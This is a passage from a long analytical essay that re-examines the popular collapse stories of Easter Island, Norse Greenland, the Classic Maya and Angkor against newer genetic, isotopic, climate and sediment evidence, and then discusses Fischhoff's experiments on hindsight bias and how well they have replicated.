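DNA provides a more independent test. People carry two copies of most of their genes. In a population with N parents who pair at random, the chance that two copies descend from the same copy in the previous generation is 1/(2N). If N falls to a tenth of its former value, that chance rises tenfold, and later generations share more of their DNA. Chromosomes are reshuffled each generation, which breaks shared stretches into shorter pieces. Longer shared stretches therefore point to more recent common ancestors, so researchers can estimate roughly when a population shrank as well as by how much.

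Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders whose remains were in a Paris museum (*Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, 2024). These people lived after the supposed crash but were probably born before the slave raids of the 1860s, so their genomes are well suited to testing whether the crash happened. Their DNA indicates that the population was smallest about 28 generations (roughly 800 years) before they were born, close to the time of settlement, and grew steadily afterward.

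Different histories can produce similar DNA, so the researchers also simulated populations that had no second crash, a second crash that 10% of people survived, or one that 50% survived. The real genomes best fitted the history with no second crash and did not fit either of the others. They are strong evidence against the fall that the ecocide account requires, from about 15,000 people to between 1,500 and 3,000, with only 10% to 20% surviving.

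The 15 genomes are much weaker evidence against a smaller loss. The study rejects crashes that killed half the population or more, but it doesn't formally exclude one that killed a third. If the population fell from 4,500 to 3,000, the chance that two gene copies share a parent copy would rise by only half, and a quick recovery would make the genetic trace even fainter. Such a loss would have been terrible for the islanders, yet the genomes might not reveal it. The method also tracks relative changes in the number of people who have children, so it can't distinguish a peak of 3,000 from one of 6,000.

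Easter Island's founding population was tiny, which might hide a later crash. *Polynesian Founder Effects* (2026) describes newer research linking Hawaii and Easter Island that found founding bottlenecks more severe than those of the Finns or the Amish. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues included a founding bottleneck in their simulations and could still distinguish a severe second crash from none.

The same genomes show that the islanders were not always as isolated as Diamond's comparison with a lonely planet suggests. About 10% of their ancestry is Native American, from contact between about 1250 and 1430. However, this contact happened near the time of settlement, so it doesn't show that anyone could still have left the island in 1600.

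### Famine, war and the statues

Flenley and colleagues list ten kinds of evidence that the society collapsed before 1722, none of which measures the size of the population. Seven concern the environment and food: extinct land birds, vanished seabirds, smaller shellfish, missing dolphin bones, declining forest, a change of fuel and the spread of stone mulching. The other three are damaged bones, obsidian points and legends of war and famine.

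The change of fuel is probably the most telling of the seven. A study of 33,000 pieces of charcoal from hearths found that islanders largely switched from wood to grass around 1640. Flenley and colleagues call this a sign of desperation. The switch is good evidence that wood had run short, but people can be short of firewood without starving. Dietary studies cited by Davis and colleagues suggest that islanders got 35% to 45% of their food from the sea. In *Diet of the prehistoric population of Rapa Nui (Easter Island, Chile)* (2017), Jarman, Larsen and colleagues studied chemical traces of diet and also interpret the evidence as adaptation and resilience. Excavations at the main statue quarry suggest that people farmed its slopes from the fourteenth century until the early nineteenth, according to *Identification of breadfruit (Artocarpus altilis) and South American crops*.

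Flenley and colleagues read the rock gardens as evidence that farmers had to work harder to feed too many people, while Davis and colleagues read them as a sustainable way to farm poor soil. Both readings are possible, because farmers often adopt a laborious technique out of need and then live on it successfully for centuries.

The evidence for war depends heavily on *mata'a*, sharp pieces of obsidian with a stem. Hunt and Lipo think that islanders used them to cut plants, and traces of wear on a few support this. Flenley and colleagues reply that researchers examined only a handful out of hundreds or thousands. They also quote Georg Forster, who visited with Captain Cook in 1774 and described spears tipped with black volcanic glass. They suggest that *mata'a* served many purposes, which seems sensible.

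Forster's testimony shows that islanders had spears in 1774, but Dutch sailors had shot 10 to 12 people there 52 years earlier, during the island's first recorded contact with Europeans. The Spanish visitors who noticed many scars came in 1770, so neither report can establish a war in the 1600s. Flenley and Bahn say that obsidian dating shows the points became more common after deforestation, and some skulls have healed or fatal wounds. So some fighting before 1722 is likely, but its scale is unknown.

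Benny Peiser, who argued in 2005 that Europeans had destroyed the society, denied that there was archaeological evidence of starvation or cannibalism. Savage Minds' *Easter Island genocide or ecocide* (2005) also quotes his objection to the legends. Most collectors wrote them down in the nineteenth century, after raiders and disease had removed the people who kept them and settlers from other islands had arrived. Stories of hunger and slaughter from that period may preserve memories of an earlier war, but they may also describe the recent past. Flenley and colleagues reply that archaeologists have no reliable way to identify cannibalism from bones. If so, the lack of skeletal evidence proves little, and the case for cannibalism has to depend on those late legends.

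Visitors' reports also help date when the statues lost their importance. In 1722 the Dutch captain Jacob Roggeveen saw people light fires in front of them and bow their heads, which suggests the cult was still active. Many platforms were still intact when the French navigator La Pérouse visited in 1786, though he said people ignored the statues. In 1868 a British naval surgeon found many statues thrown down, so at least some fell after European contact. The carvers might still have stopped work much earlier, because people can revere old statues without making new ones. DiNapoli's dates are for the platforms, so they don't establish when the last statue was carved.

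### The documented collapse

The best-documented population collapse on Easter Island came in the 1860s. Slave raiders from Peru took a third of the people, and few returned. Smallpox followed, and the population fell to about 110, according to Moreno-Mayar and colleagues. If about 3,000 people had lived there before, that was a loss of 96%, larger than the 80% to 90% loss that the ecocide account places in the 1600s.

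This would count as a collapse by Diamond's definition, and it remains a warning about what more powerful outsiders can do to a small society, but it doesn't support the claim that deforestation causes collapse. Hunt and Lipo write that the loss of the forest and the loss of the people were "separated in time and causation." The separation in time is clear for the losses of the 1860s. "Causation" is a little too strong, because islanders with more timber and better boats might have had a better chance to escape or recover, though there is no direct evidence of this.

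### How the story spread

La Pérouse wrote in 1786 that the islanders' ancestors had been imprudent to cut down their trees. In the 1950s the Norwegian explorer Thor Heyerdahl led an expedition to the island and popularised a legend of a war in which one group of islanders exterminated another. Flenley and Bahn credit the American anthropologist William Mulloy with first presenting the island's fate as a warning to the whole planet, in the 1970s. Clive Ponting opened his 1991 book *A Green History of the World* with the lessons of Easter Island. Bahn and Flenley's book appeared a year later, followed by Diamond's article in 1995 and *Collapse* in 2005.

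The main challenges to Diamond's account began around the time *Collapse* came out. Peiser attacked it that same year in *From Genocide to Ecocide, The Rape of Rapa Nui*. In 2006, Hunt published his argument about rats, and he and Lipo redated the island's settlement to about 1200. Hunt (2007), in *Rethinking Easter Island’s ecological catastrophe*, noted that scholars were using the island as a parable of global environmental problems. Hunt and Lipo repeated their case in 2009, debated Diamond online in 2011, and argued again in *The Human Transformation of Rapa Nui (Easter Island, Pacific Ocean)* (2013) that environmental change and the losses after contact were separate events. The genomes were published in 2024.

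Diamond therefore can't be blamed for ignoring this evidence in 1995, when it didn't exist, and he had little of it in 2005. Writers who repeat his account without qualification today have much less excuse. In EcoAmericas' *New research, and a new narrative, for Easter Island*, an anthropologist says archaeologists have gradually come to see the catastrophic collapse as a story rooted in early explorers' bias and ignorance of germs.

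Popular writing is changing too, but unevenly. In February, McIntosh (2026) still attributed the society's irreversible decline to deforestation and competition for prestige in *Rapa Nui Collapse and the Logic of No Return*. Four months later, Tep (2026) suggested in *What Happened to the People of Easter Island?*, a feature for the History channel's website, that the true story might be one of endurance. These two examples show that the older story survives, but we would need to count textbooks or citations to know how common it still is.

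### Why it lasted

The older story has lasted partly because it starts from facts. The island lost its forest and most of its birds, and its statues fell. Someone who checks only those facts may assume that the rest of the story is equally sound.

The older story also has a memorable scene. Curry (2011), in *The Myth(?) of Easter Island’s Ecocide*, traces Diamond's account to Bahn and Flenley's 1992 book, in which the person who felled the last tree could see that it was the last. Diamond (2004), in *Twilight at Easter*, a review of their next book, asked what that person said while felling it. Nobody knows whether such a person existed. If rats were eating the nuts, the last palm may have died of old age. Evidence about garden soils and radiocarbon curves has no comparable scene and is much harder to remember.

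Some early critics were also easy to dismiss. Savage Minds' *Rats and Europeans* (2006) regretted having cited Peiser approvingly, because his article got parts of Diamond's argument wrong and appeared in a journal that seemed hostile to environmentalism. Salon (2006) complained that gleeful conservatives were using Hunt's article as ammunition. Hunt's claims about dates and rats were testable regardless of how anyone hoped to use them, but a reader who cared about the environment could easily have mistaken the whole challenge for a political one.

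Disagreement among experts gave other writers little reason to change their story, and the news may not have spread far beyond archaeology. Davis and colleagues say that many researchers working on the island have abandoned the idea of a collapse before European contact, but that it remains prominent in ecology, the study of past environments, and mathematics. A mathematician who wants an example of a population outgrowing its resources needs only the outline of the story, and may have no reason to read the evidence from obsidian or palm nuts.

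Some defenders also think the lesson matters more than certainty about the case. Flenley and Bahn admit they haven't proved that there was an ecological disaster, but say that it probably happened and that denying it with misleading data is irresponsible. They compare humanity to someone who sees a fast car approaching and gets out of the way without waiting to be sure it will hit. This is a good argument for acting on present-day evidence of danger, but it has no bearing on what happened in the 1600s, because assuming that a past disaster occurred can't prevent it.

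The newer story can also be used to teach a moral. *Rapa Nui’s Ruin Wasn’t ‘Ecocide.’ Stop Blaming The Victims* (Eyre, 2026) blames colonisers both for the loss of the population and for convincing the world that the islanders had caused it. The first charge is well supported, but the second leaves out the archaeologists and environmental writers who made the story famous. Davis and colleagues call the island a prime example of a sustainable way of life, which fits what they say about its farming but is hard to reconcile with the loss of the forest and two dozen species of seabird.

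## Do other famous collapses hold up better?

Easter Island may just be an unusually weak example. Other famous collapses include Norse Greenland, the Classic Maya, and Angkor, the medieval Khmer capital in Cambodia. Researchers have learned a great deal about all three since the popular accounts took shape. Something did end in each place, but there is doubt about how quickly it ended, how much was lost, and whether the usual explanation is right.

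### Norse Greenland

In the popular account, Norse farmers settled Greenland during a warm period, let their animals wear out the soil, and starved when the climate cooled because they would not give up their cattle or learn from the Inuit. The archaeologist Thomas McGovern argued for this account in his doctoral dissertation but no longer believes it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Why Did Greenland’s Vikings Vanish?* (2017). He now summarises it as "Dumb Norsemen go into the north outside the range of their economy", damage the land and die when it gets cold. Most specialists held this view when Diamond wrote that the Norse had clung to values that no longer suited their conditions, so he was largely passing on expert opinion.

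One way to test whether the Norse refused to adapt is to find out what they ate. Food from the sea contains slightly more carbon-13, a heavy form of carbon, than food from Greenland's pastures, and human bone gradually takes on the same difference. Arneborg, Lynnerup and Heinemeier (2012), in *Human Diet and Subsistence Patterns in Norse Greenland AD c.980–AD c.1450*, used this to estimate how much of people's protein came from the sea. On their scale, a person who ate only land protein would score −19.2 and a person who ate only marine protein would score −13.4. For anyone in between:

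share of protein from the sea = (score + 19.2) / 5.8

A woman in her early twenties, buried at Sandnes in the Western Settlement in the late 1300s, scored −14.1. That gives 5.1/5.8, or 88%. Applying the formula to the average scores of the 56 radiocarbon-dated skeletons, leaving out a bishop who came from Norway, gives a clear trend:

| Approximate date | Skeletons | Average share of protein from the sea |
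|---|---|---|
| Before 1160 | 11 | 23% |
| 1160–1300 | 22 | 41% |
| After 1300 | 23 | 61% |

Part of this rise could come from which skeletons survive. Many of the early ones are from a single churchyard, and some may belong to recent immigrants whose bones still reflected what they had eaten in Iceland. There are also no early skeletons from two farms in the south of the Eastern Settlement whose residents ate a lot of seafood. But leaving out those two farms only lowers the last figure from 61% to 60%, so they do not explain the trend.

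Arneborg and colleagues put the marine share of the Norse diet at 15–50% for the first generations and 50–80% in the last period. By then the Norse ate more from the sea than any of the other medieval European populations in the comparison. Smithsonian magazine gives only the top of that range, 80%, as the marine share by the end, but the last three dated skeletons, from about 1430 to 1448, show shares between 45% and 52%. Three skeletons are too few to show that the trend reversed, but the whole series levels off after about 1300. So the Norse had made most of the change to marine food more than a century before they disappeared.

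Their farming changed less. The livestock bones show no sign that farmers fed their cattle and sheep on fish or seal waste, as Icelanders did in later centuries when hay was short. On small and medium farms, sheep and goats did gradually replace cattle, which need more fodder, and pigs disappeared around 1300. A defender of Diamond could reasonably say that people who ate seal while keeping cows, even on farms with hardly any pasture, were still attached to a European way of life. Arneborg and colleagues also allow for cultural barriers to further change. But this claim is much weaker than saying that the Norse starved because they would not adapt.

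Many archaeologists now suspect that the Norse came to Greenland for walrus ivory and farmed to support the hunt. In 1327, one boatload of tusks from 260 walruses was worth more than all the woollen cloth that nearly 4,000 Icelandic farms sent to the Norwegian king over six years. The Greenlanders needed this income to import iron and grain.

Greenland's walrus ivory trade ran into trouble from the mid-thirteenth century. A timeline in *Greenland Norse walrus exploitation deep into the Arctic* lists new competition from Novgorod, in Russia, and an embargo on foreign trade north and west of Bergen, which began when Greenland and Iceland submitted to the Norwegian king in the early 1260s. The Black Death later killed about half the people of Norway, Greenland's main link to Europe. Smithsonian magazine also cites Portuguese trade in African elephant ivory as a cause, but Portuguese ships didn't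 reach sub-Saharan Africa until the 1440s, far too late to explain why the Western Settlement emptied. Icelanders survived under the same embargo, so it can't be the whole explanation. *Ancient DNA reveals the chronology of walrus ivory trade from Norse Greenland* concludes that Greenland was well integrated into European trade, but that its evidence reveals less about how the colony ended.

Scientists also disagree about the cold. *Disequilibrium, Adaptation, and the Norse Settlement of Greenland* describes longer winters, more storms and more summer sea ice from the mid-thirteenth century, after a series of volcanic eruptions. But in *Prolonged drying trend coincident with the demise of Norse settlement*, Zhao, Castañeda and colleagues (2022) used sediment from a lake beside a former Norse farm to study the past climate. They found no substantial change in temperature, but the area became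 steadily drier, which would have reduced the grass farmers could store as winter feed for their animals.

Earlier temperature estimates relied on ice from a site more than 1,000 kilometres to the north and over 2,000 metres higher, according to UMass Amherst's *CNS Researchers Consider How Climate Change Drove the Vikings to Leave Greenland* (2022). The lake is clearly a better place to look, but it is only one lake, and steady temperatures beside it don't rule out more sea ice, which would have mattered to hunters and traders. The drying also peaked in the sixteenth century, after the Norse had gone.

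The sea also rose, even though the ice sheet was growing. *Sea-level rise in Southwest Greenland as a contributor to Viking abandonment*, a modelling study published in 2023, attributes the rise to the extra ice, which pulled seawater towards it by gravity and pressed down the land nearby. In the model, the sea rose by up to about 3.3 metres during the Norse period and flooded 204 square kilometres, including land at many coastal sites. These figures depend on estimates of how fast the ice grew. Flooding on this scale could have badly harmed the farms, which depended on scarce meadows near the fjords.

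Cooling, drying, flooding and lost trade could all have contributed, and nobody has worked out how much each mattered. If the colony had survived, researchers would probably list the same pressures in a study of Norse resilience and credit seal hunting for its survival.

The Norse population also peaked below the 5,000 that older accounts assumed. Smithsonian magazine reports a newer estimate of no more than 2,500, based on counts of farms and graves. *The dahliagram*, an article on how to study past human–environment interaction, gives a figure of up to 3,000 around the mid-twelfth century. The Western Settlement emptied between 1350 and 1400, and the Eastern Settlement around 1450.

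Specialists still disagree about whether the last Norse died or left. McGovern thinks they died out, with perhaps 1,000 people remaining near the end. Nearly all the men went hunting by boat every spring and summer, so a single storm could have killed a large share of them. Others think the Norse sailed away. Three letters written between 1409 and 1424 describe a wedding at Hvalsey church in 1408 and mention no hardship. The letters are consistent with an orderly departure, but also with a disaster after 1424, and people writing to confirm a marriage had little reason to describe the state of the colony. Kuta (2026) reports in *Archaeologists Searching for Evidence of a Norse Church in Greenland* that excavators confirmed another Norse church this summer when they found human remains, and still calls the disappearance unexplained.

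The Norse settlement in Greenland did end, though it lasted long enough for McNeill to question whether it was a failure. The warning about stubbornness is largely wrong. McGovern draws a grimmer warning from the newer evidence, that people can be flexible and resilient and "go extinct anyway." That depends on the Norse having died in Greenland, which specialists dispute. Whether or not they died there, a more modest warning holds, that a community of two or three thousand that relies on distant buyers for essential goods can withstand little bad luck.

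### The Classic Maya

In the popular account, Maya civilisation vanished when the rains failed, leaving its cities to the jungle. Drought is the latest favourite among the explanations whose changing popularity Wilk compared with American worries. Unlike most of the earlier ones, it can now be measured precisely enough to compare with the history of individual cities.

Between about 750 and 950, royal dynasties in the southern Maya lowlands fell and people left many of the large cities. But *Northeast Yucatan hurricane activity during the Maya Classic and Postclassic periods* notes that northern cities flourished while southern ones emptied. Drought alone doesn't easily explain this, because the north is drier. The south-east of the Yucatán Peninsula gets 1,200 to 1,600 millimetres of rain a year, and the north-west only 300 to 600. Maya builders went on carving dates into monuments until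 at least 998.

The best recent measurements of rainfall come from a stalagmite in a cave in north-west Yucatán. In *Classic Maya response to multiyear seasonal droughts in Northwest Yucatán, Mexico*, James, Carolin and colleagues (2025) counted its yearly layers, each about a millimetre thick, and took around 12 samples from each one. Dripping water leaves more of a heavy form of oxygen in the stone when there is less rain, so the samples let the researchers separate the wet season from the dry season. This matters because Maya farmers cleared and burned their fields in the dry season and planted just before the rains, so their crop depended on the summer rain.

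James and colleagues counted a drought when the wet season was unusually dry for at least three years running. There were eight between 871 and 1021. The longest lasted 13 years, from 929 to 942, whereas the longest in local written records from 1500 to 1900 lasted 10. "Unusually dry" means more than one standard deviation from the stalagmite's own average, so it is relative to the rest of the record. The count can't show how many millimetres of rain fell, and they don't estimate it.

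A three-year drought could certainly kill people. Under one classification, several years without normal rain would cut the number of edible plant species available by 89%, and maize, beans and squash would largely fail. Famines after crop failures in the colonial period killed an estimated 20% to 50% of the Maya population. The colonial Maya were also living with conquest and new diseases, so the same drought might have killed fewer people in the ninth century. No comparable record of deaths exists for the Classic period, and the end of monument building is a poor substitute, because people can stay in a city after its rulers stop putting up monuments.

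James and colleagues compared the droughts with the histories of two nearby centres, Uxmal and Chichén Itzá. Uxmal's dated inscriptions run only from 895 to 907. Droughts struck in 893–897, 899–905 and 912–916, and the city's political system probably ended around 950, soon after the 13-year drought. The researchers suggest that the first three droughts were severe enough to destabilise society and stop monument building, although careful water management sustained the state for a while.

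This is plausible, but the match in timing is weaker evidence than it looks. The stalagmite's dates could be off by six years in either direction. On the published dates, Uxmal's last inscription falls between two droughts, but moving the droughts six years earlier or later would put it during one. Droughts also took up about half the years between 893 and 942, so an event placed at random in that period would have a roughly even chance of falling in one.

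Chichén Itzá, about 94 kilometres from the cave on the other side from Uxmal, had a different history. Its older district declined during the same droughts, but a newer part of the city recovered and prospered until the late 900s. Several differences could explain this:

- **Water:** Uxmal was in the Puuc hills, which had fertile soil but no accessible permanent water, so people depended on reservoirs and cisterns that needed regular rain.
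- **Trade and tribute:** Chichén Itzá collected tribute from a large part of Yucatán, which may have softened the effect of drought, and it may have traded maize for more durable goods from central Mexico.
- **Timing:** After 942, multi-year droughts came more than a decade apart, with wetter spells in between, which gave a city that had survived the worst years time to recover.

Chichén Itzá declined too, between about 1025 and 1050, when other records suggest an even worse drought. The stalagmite stopped growing for about 45 years from around 1021, possibly because too little water was dripping, although the drip may have moved. The dates of many buildings at Chichén Itzá are still disputed, so archaeologists may have to revise this comparison.

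None of this can show what started the decline in the south. The stalagmite record begins in 871, more than a century after the trouble there began, and it comes from the opposite end of the peninsula. *Decline in seasonal predictability potentially destabilized Classic Maya societies* uses a more relevant record, from a cave in Belize. It reports that the south had severe drought between 700 and 800, and that the timing of the rains became much harder to predict. Farmers who plant for rain that arrives late can lose a crop even in a year of normal total rainfall. Southern rulers may therefore have lost support because harvests kept failing unexpectedly. Drought also threatened the north, but the north had its own water supplies, trade routes and political alliances.

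The south's experience is still a serious warning, since many cities lost their rulers and most of their people, and drought probably made matters worse. But it doesn't support the claim that a drought ended Maya civilisation. The decline took about two centuries across the whole region, which is too slow to be a collapse by Tainter's definition, although individual dynasties may have fallen quickly enough to meet it. Maya people also survived the decline. Colonial officials counted Maya farmers in Yucatán, and Maya farmers still live there, some of them worried about unpredictable rain.

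### Angkor

According to *The Environmental Impact of Cambodia's Ancient City of Mahendraparvata (Phnom Kulen)*, Angkor was the largest city on Earth before industrialisation, covering nearly 1,000 square kilometres and possibly housing more than 750,000 people at its height. In the popular account, it fell in 1431, when an army from Ayutthaya, a kingdom in what is now Thailand, sacked it. The historian Lawrence Briggs called the blow "definitive, complete, and irremediable". Even this traditional account includes a long loss of power before the sack, but retellings that focus on 1431 tend to leave it out.

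The written evidence for Angkor's fall in 1431 is poor. Sources contradict one another about the Ayutthayan occupation, which supposedly lasted 12 to 15 years, and Cambodian accounts of the fall developed between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries. Some people went on living at Angkor, and major building work took place there into the sixteenth century.

Penny, Hall and colleagues (2019), in *Geoarchaeological evidence from Angkor, Cambodia, reveals a gradual decline*, examined mud from the moat of Angkor Thom, the walled city at Angkor's centre, for signs of the decline. They reasoned that a busy district leaves traces in a nearby moat. Fires leave charcoal, clearing and planting change the pollen, and bare roads and markets shed mineral dust. These traces should drop suddenly if people fled within a few years, but fade over several generations if they drifted away.

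The traces of land use near the south gate began to fade around 1316, about two decades after the last known inscription marking the consecration of a monument at Angkor, in 1295. By the end of the fourteenth century, swamp plants had overgrown that part of the moat, so nobody was maintaining it. All of this happened before the Ayutthayan army arrived.

The evidence comes from one spot, and the dating model effectively ignored three of the nine radiocarbon dates because they were so far out of order. One sample from near the bottom of the moat could date from any time between 1051 and 1264. The year 1316 could easily be wrong by several decades. The decline could have started after 1431 only if that date were wrong by more than a century, which is much less likely.

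The mud is also poor evidence of what happened in 1431 itself. By about 1420, a floating mat of vegetation covered the sampling site, which can trap dust before it reaches the bottom. Penny and colleagues found little sign of this when they compared mineral and plant material through the core as a whole, but that test is less informative about the top few centimetres, where the mat was thickest. They have good evidence that the decline began before 1431, but an attack could still have driven out many of the people who remained.

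Drought and damaged waterworks are the main rival explanation. On the usual view, people left Angkor because its huge network of canals and reservoirs, on which the city depended, had failed. Researchers have linked the network's breakdown to unstable rainfall in the mid-fourteenth and early fifteenth centuries. An older theory, from the archaeologist Bernard-Philippe Groslier, blamed the decay of the irrigation system and the clearing of forests. Penny and colleagues accept that the breakdown ended Angkor as a viable settlement, but they suggest that it happened partly because the ruling elite had already left and nobody organised repairs.

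The order of events fits their suggestion, but the dates aren't precise enough to establish it. Only about three or four decades separate 1316 from the mid-fourteenth-century droughts, and the dating error could be that large. Each problem may also have made the other worse, as damaged canals persuaded some people to leave and fewer remained to mend them. The pollen and charcoal don't show who left. The elite had reasons to go regardless of the weather, since towns nearer the Mekong had better access to sea trade and were farther from hostile neighbours.

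People in the surrounding countryside may hardly have moved. Groslier argued that farming returned to older patterns after the administration had gone. People stayed at Koh Ker well after its brief period as a Khmer capital, according to *Re-evaluating the occupation history of Koh Ker, Cambodia, during the Angkor period*. Historians who date the end of a Khmer city by its last royal inscription or temple are therefore likely to place it too early.

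Angkor may work as a warning about maintenance, though it doesn't work as one about sudden collapse. A city that depends on a large water system is in trouble if the people who organise repairs lose interest or leave. To make that case with Angkor, a writer would need better evidence about whether people left before or after the damage.

### How far the field has moved

Middleton reviewed research from 2012 to 2023 and found that archaeologists had moved away from apocalyptic stories and become less willing to say that the environment decides what happens to a society. His six main cases include the Classic Maya and Easter Island, but not Greenland or Angkor. Research on those two has changed in the same way, most plainly in McGovern's rejection of his own dissertation. James and colleagues also write that a single cause doesn't fit the varied evidence from the Maya region, although their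 study is about drought and they could have gained attention by claiming more.

Archaeologists still look for lessons in past collapses. Middleton reports that they increasingly study resilience, fragility and vulnerability in the light of present-day threats, and that people increasingly recognise the value of this work for sustainable development. The stories are now less dramatic, but archaeologists still risk reading current concerns into the past. News about the research also still tends to favour one cause. Zhao and colleagues conclude that drying mattered more than minor temperature changes in Greenland, which does not rule out trade, plague and rising seas as other causes. UMass Amherst's news story opens by saying that drought, rather than cold, helped drive the Norse out, and mentions economic and social pressures only near the end.

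Archaeologists working in the Americas have begun to point out an opposite danger. Excavations there contradict the idea that whole peoples disappeared, but too much emphasis on continuity makes the period after a collapse look calmer and more uniform than it was. Some communities broke up, others moved or formed new alliances, and life could change a great deal within a generation. Maya people are still here, but we can infer very little from that about what happened to a family in a southern city whose king had gone and whose neighbours were leaving. Too much emphasis on continuity also denies survivors credit for the new ways of living they had to build.

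"Gradual decline" can hide hardship in the same way. A decline over a century looks slow to an archaeologist reading a mud core in which each centimetre covers about ten years. The people of Angkor may have experienced it as several bad years separated by long quiet periods, which the core could not distinguish from a steady decline. "Transformation" is a fair description of what happened to the kingdom, but it doesn't show that the change was painless.

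### Which popular account holds up best

The Maya account holds up best of the three. Many southern cities lost their rulers and most of their people, and drought is a credible part of the explanation. But the account wrongly treats the whole region as one society, compresses two centuries into a single event, and implies that the Maya themselves disappeared.

Greenland ranks second. The popular account is right that the Norse settlements ended completely, whereas the Maya and the Khmer did not disappear. But people tell the story mainly for its moral, that the settlers refused to adapt, and evidence from the skeletons contradicts most of that. A writer who only needs an example of a community that ended could reasonably rank Greenland first.

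Angkor comes last, because the popular account is mostly about a date, 1431. The city did cease to be the capital, and the army from Ayutthaya may well have hastened the end, but the centre had already been emptying for about a century.

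## Could the decline have been recognised at the time?

Anyone who knows that Angkor emptied can see a warning in its overgrown moat, and anyone who knows that the Norse disappeared from Greenland can see one in the competition from Novgorod's ivory. People living in those places knew some of the same facts but not the outcome. A writer who says they ignored the signs is claiming that someone could have read those signs at the time, which is very hard to judge fairly once the outcome is known.

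### Fischhoff's experiments

Research on hindsight bias began with *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 1975 paper by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff. Students in Israel read passages of about 150 words on events they were unlikely to know about. One described a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and the mountains suited their raids. British troops suffered from extreme heat and cold, and their officers learned caution only after several defeats.

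Fischhoff divided the readers at random into five groups. One group got only the passage. The other four also got a final sentence that presented one of four endings as true, a different one for each group, so three of those groups got a false ending. All the readers then estimated from the passage how likely each ending had been.

| Ending | Estimate by readers who got no ending | Estimate by readers who got this ending |
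|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The British won, but readers who believed a false ending also judged that ending more likely. Every group was judging the same war from the same passage, so the right-hand column should add up to about 100%, as the middle one does, but it adds up to 171%.

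Fischhoff also used a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two psychotherapy cases, and he ran two of the four events twice, which gave 24 comparisons. In all 24, readers thought an ending more likely if they believed it had happened. The difference ranged from 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points and averaged 10.8. On average, knowing an ending roughly doubled the odds readers gave it, and the odds rose most for endings that the uninformed readers had thought unlikely. Only 2.1% of the informed readers treated the outcome as inevitable by giving it a probability of 100%.

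The ending also affected which facts readers thought mattered. On a seven-point scale, one set of students rated the relevance of the British officers' slowness to learn caution at 4.28 if they were given no ending, 5.78 if they believed the British had won, and 4.11 if they believed the Gurkhas had. This effect may matter more for histories of collapse than the shift in probability. Once readers know that a society failed, they focus on its cleared forests or unpaid soldiers and overlook facts that pointed the other way.

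Learning how an event ended can reasonably change someone's estimate of how likely that ending was. A reader who learns that the Gurkhas won, for example, might infer that the climate really was crippling the British. So the first experiment alone can't show that the informed readers made a mistake. In the second, Fischhoff gave 80 students an ending for each event and asked them to answer as they would have without it. Their estimates for that ending were still 9.2 points above those of uninformed readers, only slightly less than the 10.8 in the first experiment. In the third, 94 students guessed what other students, who did not know the ending, had said. Those who had been given an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who had not. This is plainly an error, because an ending can't have influenced people who never heard it.

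The second experiment's weakest evidence came from the passage on the Gurkha war, the one most like a history of an empire in trouble. Being told of a British victory raised the average estimate only from 29.4% to 29.8%, and estimates for two of the other endings fell slightly. Fischhoff attributed this to chance, and the overall result does not depend on this passage.

*Hindsight* (1974), Fischhoff's earlier report on the same research, gives an example from outside the laboratory. That spring, Carl Cletus Bowles, a convicted murderer and model prisoner, escaped while on an overnight pass from the Oregon State Penitentiary. A local newspaper wrote that his record, "as we read it now", showed that he could not be trusted. If he had come back, his good behaviour in prison would have looked like evidence of reform. Fischhoff remarks that the lesson for the warden seems to be not to issue passes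 to prisoners who are obviously going to escape. A more useful lesson is that predictions about prisoners are often wrong and prisons have to plan for this.

### How well the finding holds up

Later research supports a smaller effect than the Gurkha table suggests. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it likely, which corresponds to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found a similar average difference of 0.39 standard deviations. With a difference of 0.39, a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome will give it a higher probability than a randomly chosen person who doesn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

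Both analyses found larger effects for trivia questions than for other material, and Guilbault and colleagues found smaller ones for real events and case histories. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham calculated that the bias would change the decisions of between 0% and about 25% of people, depending on the situation.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment and two failed ones. The success, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* by Chen and colleagues (2021), had 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* by Seda and colleagues (2025), tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between judgments made with and without the outcome, with a pooled effect of only 0.12. Both failures looked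 at symptoms of depression and have very similar titles, so they may not be independent. Given the many other studies in the meta-analyses, hindsight bias is probably real, but these mixed results are a reason not to assume that it adds about 11 points to every judgment of the past.

Hindsight bias could distort real histories more than the passages used in laboratory studies. Fischhoff's readers all had the same facts, so only their interpretation could change. A historian of a collapse chooses which facts to include, and usually knows the ending before choosing. By the time readers get the book, the facts that made survival look likely may be missing. *I knew it all along*, a doctoral dissertation, found that authors with more hindsight bias wrote more distorted articles, and that reading such an article can increase the reader's bias. Someone who reads several popular books on Easter Island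 may therefore get the same distortion repeatedly while thinking that the books confirm one another.

### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, divide the bias into three kinds:

- **Memory distortion** is misremembering an earlier prediction ("I said it would happen").
- **Inevitability** is the belief that events could not have gone otherwise ("it had to happen").
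- **Foreseeability** is the belief that one could have predicted the event oneself ("I knew it would happen").

Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their answers. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. This memory distortion hardly matters for ancient collapses such as that of the Maya, since modern historians made no predictions beforehand that they could misremember. It matters more for recent crises, because people who lived through them may sincerely but wrongly remember having expected them.

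In writing about collapse, it is easy to confuse whether a fall was inevitable with whether it was foreseeable. The Greenland Norse, for example, may have had no realistic way to survive and no way to know it. A society can also fall to a danger that its people could see and could have avoided. A society is to blame for its own fall only if its people could have both foreseen the danger and avoided it, so a writer who makes the fall look inevitable weakens the case for blame.

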